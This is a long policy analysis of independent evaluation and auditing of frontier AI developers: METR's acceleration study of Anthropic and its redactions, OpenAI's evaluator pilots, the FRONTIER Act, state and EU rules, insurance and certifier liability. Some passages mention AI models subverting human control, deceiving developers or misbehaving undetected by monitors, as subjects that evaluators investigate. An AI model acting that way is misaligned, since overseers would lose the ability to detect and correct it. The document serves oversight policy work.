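METR published its most important results so far on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, including about fifteen interviews, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR saw data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of internal models. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic even shared forecasts of how a future model would perform.

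METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that number.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A sceptical reader could therefore accept all the public data and still doubt that the pace of progress had doubled.

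The evidence that METR found more informative might settle such doubts, but Anthropic redacted most of it. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish.

METR's access revealed something outsiders couldn't have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it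 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

| Source | What it gives for the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, possibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate of overall progress, November | About 2, plausibly between 1.3 and 3 |

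The last figure covers progress from all causes, while the August estimates concern how much AI speeds up research, so they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private central estimate, but readers could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was well short of that. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already crossed. Anthropic also let METR publish the comparison, which is some evidence that it doesn't use redactions to hide embarrassing findings.

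### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November and calls them a first phase. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise to give evaluators access to some of the resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality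 and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more worrying because if Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but not the public.

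Apollo's assignment looked broader. Besides the questions about training and detection above, its staff were to examine whether tests could provoke models into subverting human control and whether this had happened during internal use. But Apollo described its access as "scoped" from the start, and the two sides soon disagreed about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not answer its main questions. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

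Outsiders can't judge who is right without the full contract. OpenAI had promised Apollo access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, and those words leave a lot of room for disagreement. But Apollo had negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so people learned of the dispute within three weeks of the pilot's announcement instead of having to wait for the final report.

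### Conversations with staff

An evaluator may learn more from an hour with an engineer than from a week of reading logs. But under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a company should be able to correct mistakes before they are published. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide which parts of what employees say evaluators can use as evidence. It is most restrictive when an employee is the only source, as could happen if a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting and nobody wrote it down.

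Staff also have to feel able to talk. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers disagreed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove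 sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so it may have had good grounds for dismissing them. Companies need to protect secrets, including from careless employees who mean well. But the researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting them answer questions without fear of dismissal for an honest mistake.

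### The two companies' terms

The table compares what is known of METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
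| Payment | None for METR's November study, but free tokens | None to Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control of the text | No veto since October | Transluce has editorial control, with two restrictions |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential or non-public information; with Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing the effect of redactions | Allowed | Allowed |
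| Unreleased models | METR's public estimate uses their benchmark scores | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Use of staff conversations | About 15 interviews informed the November study | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Full report | Refused to a UK parliamentary committee | Transluce's goes to a board committee |

Anthropic gives its evaluators wider access than OpenAI does, and METR has already published results that Transluce's terms would forbid. The wording of Apollo's agreement looks more protective against redactions than METR's, because it rules out removing a finding just for being unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask to remove confidential evidence behind the finding. None of the pilots announced in November has produced a full report, so it is too early to know which company will redact more in practice.

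Disputes at OpenAI also stay mostly inside the company. Transluce would take a disagreement first to its contact there, then to executives, and finally to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of management but is still part of the organisation Transluce is assessing.

### What a redaction notice can repair

Both companies let evaluators disclose that a redaction occurred and whether it affected their conclusions. METR used this right in its November study to add a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew from the table that the benchmark index was only part of METR's case. Without it, they might have judged METR's conclusion by the weaker remaining evidence.

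A notice is less informative if a developer redacts as a matter of routine. Suppose that 30% of evaluations contain damaging evidence and that the developer always redacts it. The developer also redacts harmless but commercially sensitive evidence in a share *r* of the other evaluations. A reader who sees a redaction notice should then estimate the chance of damaging evidence as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*r*)

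The chance is 81% if *r* is 10%, which makes the notice a serious warning, but only 32% if *r* is 90%, barely above the 30% the reader would have assumed without it. A company that redacts nearly everything can therefore hide a bad result among harmless ones. Evaluators can counter this by describing what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusion it supports. METR tried this but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

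A notice also doesn't let anyone else examine the evidence, which matters a lot when the evidence is ambiguous. METR disclosed that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Another scientist might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

Cotra had argued in September for what she calls evidence transparency. She accepted that readers will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thought they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would bring in scientists with no stake in a developer's success and help everyone tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the findings about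 as well as she could, even though METR hadn't published its prompts or code. Readers of the November study were much less able to interpret its findings.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work.

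This argument has merit. If METR is right that AI development is speeding up, and if that is dangerous, explaining how Anthropic achieved the speedup could increase the danger. Redaction rights also make companies more willing to share information. Anthropic probably wouldn't have given METR its forecasts for a future model if METR had been free to publish them. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter auditing, agree that developers are entitled to keep many details confidential.

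It also seems unlikely that Anthropic was trying to hide the result. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a UK parliamentary committee in a letter that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. But the same redaction right would apply to a conclusion that Anthropic disputed. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to protect information that could help a competitor, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

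Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra points out that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private. They mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which often leave out the details needed to copy it.

A sensible rule would treat methods and results differently. A developer has a strong case for removing details of how it trains a model, but a much weaker case for removing findings about how often the model deceived its testers. Some evidence would be hard to classify, since a precise measure of progress can help rivals estimate how well a method works. Even so, the rule would not allow a blanket ban on publication like the one on Transluce's results about internal-only models.

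### Full disclosure to a public body

An evaluator could instead publish a redacted report and give the full version confidentially to someone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose sharing unredacted audit reports with company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce's full report will go to OpenAI's board committee, which could help the board challenge management but doesn't give the public an outside check.

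On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's study and asked about the basis for the redactions. White replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

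A regulator or a government testing institute with secure facilities would be more suitable for handling trade secrets than a parliamentary committee, since much of a committee's work is public. Its staff could read the full report, check whether the redactions matched the company's stated reasons, form their own view of the ambiguous evidence, and tell the public whether they agreed with the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions for auditors that might work here too, such as letting only a few people see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

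Such a body would need a legal right to the report, because Anthropic's reply shows that a request may not be enough. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the November evidence, but a standing legal duty would cover every evaluation and wouldn't depend on politicians noticing a particular one.

Companies could reasonably fear leaks, which become more likely as more people see a report. The public would also have to trust the government body, which might have its own reasons to stay quiet, such as wanting its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals. This would still improve on the current position, in which only the company that made the redactions can let anyone check them.

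### Whether developers act on the findings

Access and publication are most useful if somebody fixes the problems evaluators find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

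Only a minority of these findings were warnings about a particular model or developer. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they could point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding.

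The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers probably responded to more than 14% of serious warnings, but nobody outside the companies knows the true rate. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, and either would count as no response. Evaluators who work with a developer before release may also see it fix problems that never appear in a public report. Brundage and colleagues describe government tests that led to fixes of this kind.

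The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Developers could start with a simple version that requires them to respond publicly to each serious finding within a fixed period. They would say whether they had fixed the problem, were still working on it or disputed it, and why. The evaluator would then need enough continued access to test the fix, which none of the short pilots at OpenAI guarantees.

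## Who should certify, and who should supervise the certifiers

Evaluators can warn the public about a model, but in the United States a developer that disagrees can usually release it anyway. A certificate would constrain developers more than a warning if customers or insurers refused to accept a system without one, or if the law required one. Somebody would then have to decide who may issue certificates and check that the issuers do honest work.

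Proposals for arranging this differ mainly in who appoints the examiner, who sets the requirements and what follows a bad finding.

| Model | Who appoints the examiner | Who sets the requirements | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The government | Legislators or the agency | In Britain, advice to the developer; in the EU, possible orders and fines |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the firm, from a list of licence-holders | The state sets the outcome; each verifier proposes its own methods | No certificate; the state may intervene |
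| Auditors the firm hires | The firm | The firm, on topics the law lists | A published report and perhaps a fine |
| Supervised auditors | The firm, from registered auditors | The supervisor sets the rules for auditing | A critical audit opinion; penalties for auditors who did poor work |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, as a condition of cover | A higher premium, or no cover and so no permission to operate |

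Governments can combine these models. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents thought that combining private verification with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as private verification alone.

### Testing by public agencies

The UK AI Security Institute can't demand access to a model or stop a release, so developers can ignore its findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on developers' cooperation. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would have strengthened CAISI, but ArcaMax reported that it would authorise $100 million a year for only three years and then end the centre's powers.

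The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

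A public agency has no customers to lose, but critics doubt that it can hire people who understand the technology. The UK institute has 100 or more technical staff, which suggests that a government can hire such people if it pays for them. Private examiners face the same competition for staff. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that developers lure away qualified auditors with lucrative offers. The difficulty of hiring is therefore a weak reason to prefer private examiners.

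Political pressure is harder to guard against. An agency might go easy on a national champion, or be tough on a company that had offended the president. Fixed terms for its leaders and published reasons for its decisions would help. Handing testing to private verifiers would remove less of this risk than it seems, because a government would still decide who gets a licence.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

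The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how others have adapted the idea. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, favours a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

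For the hiring tool, the state might rule that equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups must have similar chances of being shortlisted. Several licensed verifiers would each devise a way to test for this, and the software company would hire one of them. The state would later check outcomes in real workplaces, and could revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved discriminatory tools.

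Supporters of private verification argue that developers understand their systems better than legislators do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and have a reason to improve their tests because they compete with each other. The state would only have to define the result it wants.

However, verifiers might compete by being lenient. AI Frontiers calls it a key design flaw that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. The evidence from Gujarat and bond ratings suggests this worry is realistic. Fathom replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

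The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from being lenient only if the government is likely enough to notice. Suppose a verifier can win a client worth $20 million in profit by being lenient, but would lose a licence worth $100 million if the government found out. It has a financial reason to be strict only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If only a catastrophe would reveal the leniency, and the chance of one is 1%, the expected penalty is $1 million. A supervisor who re-examined a quarter of all assessments, and always recognised leniency, would raise the expected penalty to $25 million.

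Licensed competition therefore suits harms that are frequent and countable. For example, an inspector could compare thousands of shortlists to check whether a verifier had been too lenient with hiring tools. Licensed competition is less suited to rare catastrophes, such as a pandemic caused by a biological weapon, because nobody should wait for one to find out whether a verifier had been too lenient.

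### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to replace their June draft. It would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and treats their developers differently according to size:

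- A *large* developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework.
- A *very large* developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and practices were adequate.

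The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, stresses this distinction between compliance and adequacy. A developer might promise to check for dangerous biological knowledge with ten easy questions. If it asked all ten, it would pass a compliance audit, but an IVO could object that the questions were useless.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods and how it would keep them current. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and expert panels could advise on licences. The developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This is a big improvement on the voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the developer couldn't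 remove anything before a public official had read it.

The bill defines adequate safety as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO might therefore have to weigh new medicines against the chance of a man-made pandemic. That judgement is at least as political as it is technical, and Kalkar and colleagues would leave such choices to legislators.

The bill also requires an IVO to be independent of the whole AI industry, although the industry would supply its income. So few companies spend $10 billion on AI that each IVO would depend heavily on every client. If six companies qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its business. The Under Secretary would have to address this in the rules on conflicts of interest, perhaps by assigning IVOs to developers.

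It is also unclear whether the government could run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up that office. The bill would also give the Under Secretary only 180 days to write rules for both safety frameworks and IVOs. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients. If the office never licensed any, these developers would face only the compliance audit.

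After a bad finding, the IVO would recommend corrections. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Many serious weaknesses would not meet that threshold. For example, an IVO might find that a developer's monitoring missed half of its models' misbehaviour, which could be dangerous without posing an imminent risk.

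The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. This would spare developers from differing state rules, but would keep states from filling gaps in a weak federal system. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

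President Trump signed an executive order, apparently Executive Order 14409, in the week the June draft appeared. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* interpreted the order as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least where they affect national security. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't make private companies hire verifiers unless a statute already gives an agency the power to require this. A later president can also revoke the order.

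### The state laws

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois added a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty from January 2028 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

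The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no such standards exist for AI yet. No official licenses auditors or decides who is competent. The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares, but it's less clear whether it covers a large consulting business like Accenture's.

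Illinois auditors check only compliance. The law lists the topics a developer's safety framework must cover, such as dangerous capabilities and internal use, and lets the developer choose its own thresholds. A weak framework could therefore pass if the developer followed it. The audits are still useful, because a developer couldn't quietly drop its promises when a competitor released a better model.

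The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may redact trade secrets and security information. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copies too. The law could easily have let a public official check the redactions, but it doesn't. The audit can't stop a release, but if a developer breaks its own framework or skips the audit, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. Even the higher amount is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

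California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028. It doesn't require anyone to hire one. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

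Earlier versions were more ambitious. One would have created a commission to set assessment standards, according to the California Assembly. AI Frontiers describes another that would have protected companies from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Dropping that protection was probably wise, since nobody yet knows how good the assessments will be.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law must join a public register, where anyone can report misconduct. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest mentions no such ban. Without one, an auditor could write a favourable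 report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register, arguing that registration was premature without objective standards and would lead to questionable audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Customers might mistake a registration number for proof of quality, but a register also lets the state find auditors and remove dishonest ones. California's IVO criteria are also due a year before registration becomes compulsory.

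Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme that companies join voluntarily, and the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) requires an evaluation of the results. Virginia has only ordered a study, but Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

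| Law | Who must undergo examination | Who approves the examiners | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | The same agency keeps the register | Registration from January 2029 |
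| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | Enacted in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large developers for compliance; very large ones also for adequacy | Commerce Department, for IVOs only | In committee |

None of these laws would require the software company to have its hiring tool examined. New York City does require bias audits of such tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the city's law appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

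### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act covers many everyday uses that American laws on frontier AI do not. It classes systems as high-risk if they affect matters such as recruitment, education, credit or policing. The Act requires an assessment before these systems are sold, but providers usually carry it out themselves.

If the software company sold its hiring tool in Germany, it would check its own quality controls and technical documents against the Act. It would then sign a declaration, add the CE mark used on European products, and register the tool in an EU database. No outsider would have to examine the tool first, so in ISO/IEC terms this is a first-party declaration. A customer might still mistake the CE mark for outside approval.

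A *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, is involved mainly in assessing biometric systems and AI inside regulated products. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which often includes a notified body.

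The Act's independence rules for notified bodies are stricter than those in Illinois. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Its staff can't have helped design, sell or use the system, and it can't do consulting that would compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance. The rule about competitors would apply to a case like Goodfire's if Anthropic still holds its investment.

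But providers normally choose and pay their notified body, so they can still look for a lenient one. A notified body may also check very little, as a medical device case shows. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland oversaw the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier made eight visits, all announced in advance. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. An AI certifier could run unannounced tests on the version customers are using.

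General-purpose models such as Claude have separate rules. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that may pose "systemic risks". The code makes exceptions if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. Kahn notes that the code also expects developers to give outside evaluators free access. The developer still picks the evaluator, but the AI Office can question that choice and use its own powers if the results look inadequate.

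The EU amended the timetable in 2026, largely because the technical standards were late. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: duties began for new general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission could begin enforcing them.
- 2 December 2027: the rules start for high-risk uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: they start for high-risk AI inside regulated products, a year later than planned.

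### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues look to American accounting for a way to supervise AI auditors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* recounts how accountants built common standards, licences and codes of conduct over decades, often after scandals. In 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the rules and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

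The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits and can fine or bar people who do poor work. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least once every three years. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules.

A similar board for AI could choose a few finished audits at random, read the auditors' working papers and repeat some of their tests. This would catch a lenient auditor before a disaster happened, which the licensing model doesn't do. It would also help buyers. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that accreditation is the first thing he would build.

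The board could test auditors as well as review their paperwork, since an auditor with impressive staff and excellent records might still miss a flaw in a model. Kalkar and colleagues recommend independent proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. For example, the board could give several auditors the same model with a hidden flaw and see which of them found it.

Supervisors can be compromised too. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the accounting board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked some of those audits before the inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI board would be at greater risk, because it would have to recruit from a field of a few hundred people who often know each other. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers may share ideas about which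 risks matter, so the board's inspectors could overlook the same problems. Cooling-off periods would help with job moves, and inspectors from other fields, such as medicine or employment law, could bring different assumptions.

### A few licensed firms

Licences and inspections could also leave the market to a few large firms that can afford to comply. California's AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, on certain conditions. A small university group might know far more about biological risk than an accounting firm but be unable to afford a licence.

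Examiners are harder to discipline when there are few of them. Transparency Coalition, which supports third-party audits, cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts as proof that fraud can destroy an auditor. The collapse also left only four accounting firms of that size, and a regulator might hesitate to reduce the number to three. If only two IVOs could assess frontier models, revoking one licence would leave every developer with the same examiner.

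The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a licensed IVO subcontract some of the work to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. The university group could then test for biological risk without running a full audit business. The specialists would still have to meet the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. A government could also keep enough staff of its own to take over an assessment temporarily. This would be expensive, but without it the power to revoke a licence might never be used against a large IVO.

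### Making insurers do the checking

Compulsory insurance would make it illegal for a developer to operate without liability cover. Before agreeing to a policy, an insurer would examine the developer, set a price and perhaps require repairs. AI Frontiers prefers this to IVOs because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it covered a dangerous system, whereas an IVO that approved one might eventually lose its licence.

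Some of this could happen without a law. Kahn reports that companies selling business-interruption insurance could demand audits of the AI their customers depend on. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing. The donation makes commercial sense because the insurer needs someone to check compliance with its standards. AVERI says it doesn't intend to conduct audits itself.

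Insurance would suit the hiring tool reasonably well. Discrimination claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn which safeguards reduce them, and the software company would pay lower premiums if it adopted those safeguards. But this works only if applicants can win their cases. If they can't find out why the tool rejected them, few will sue, and the insurer will have little reason to care whether the tool is fair.

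Catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If the risk were the same for every developer in every year, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance of up to about 14% per developer. The fair price of $1 billion of cover for one developer could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $140 million a year. Insurers could study near misses and technical tests to narrow the range, but then they would depend on the same uncertain science as everyone else.

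An insurer also cares only about the harm it would have to pay for. If better monitoring halved a developer's annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, society would save $5 billion a year on average. But if the developer's insurance policy paid at most $1 billion, most of the loss would fall on people outside the contract. The insurer would save only $5 million, so it wouldn't demand monitoring that cost $50 million.

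The American nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Plant operators buy private insurance up to a fixed amount, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared pool. The law limits their total liability. A shared pool would give AI developers a reason to worry about each other's safety, but a liability limit would still leave the public to bear the worst losses. The nuclear industry also has a public regulator that can shut down a plant. Insurance would be useful for frontier AI alongside such a regulator, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

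### When a certifier gets it wrong

Certifiers might also be more careful if victims could sue them. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved who would be liable if a system passed an independent evaluation and later caused harm. This uncertainty discourages new evaluators, who could face enormous claims, and gives insurers little basis for covering them.

The strictest rule would make certifiers pay whenever a system they approved caused harm, even if they had done careful work. Langenbucher argues against this strict liability in *AI Gatekeepers*. Accountants have settled principles to follow, but AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. A certifier might correctly report that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and then face a claim that it disadvantages disabled applicants. The public may believe a certificate covers much more than the certifier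 examined.

Langenbucher expects certifiers to respond with excessive and inefficient monitoring. They might run hundreds of tests that look good in court but reveal little about the system, and pass the cost on to clients. Some would probably leave the market, and the rest might refuse to certify anything new.

Defenders of strict liability could reply that reputation won't discipline certifiers who don't have one yet. Langenbucher accepts that newcomers have little to lose and so have a reason to issue overly positive certificates. She proposes instead to accredit certifiers under rules like those for Europe's notified bodies, and to make them disclose their methods collectively while giving each client a short certificate or score. Client companies would also need something like an audit committee, so that the certifier doesn't deal only with the managers whose work it is judging.

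Disclosure alone seems too weak for a certifier that knowingly skips tests, and the near-immunity that the June draft offered IVOs would make this problem worse. A middle course would be to hold certifiers liable for carelessness, require them to carry insurance, and let courts use a supervisor's published standards to help decide whether a certifier was careful. A certifier that followed those standards and reported its limits honestly would have a good defence even if the system later failed, unlike one that approved the hiring tool without testing it.

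## Who sets the yardstick

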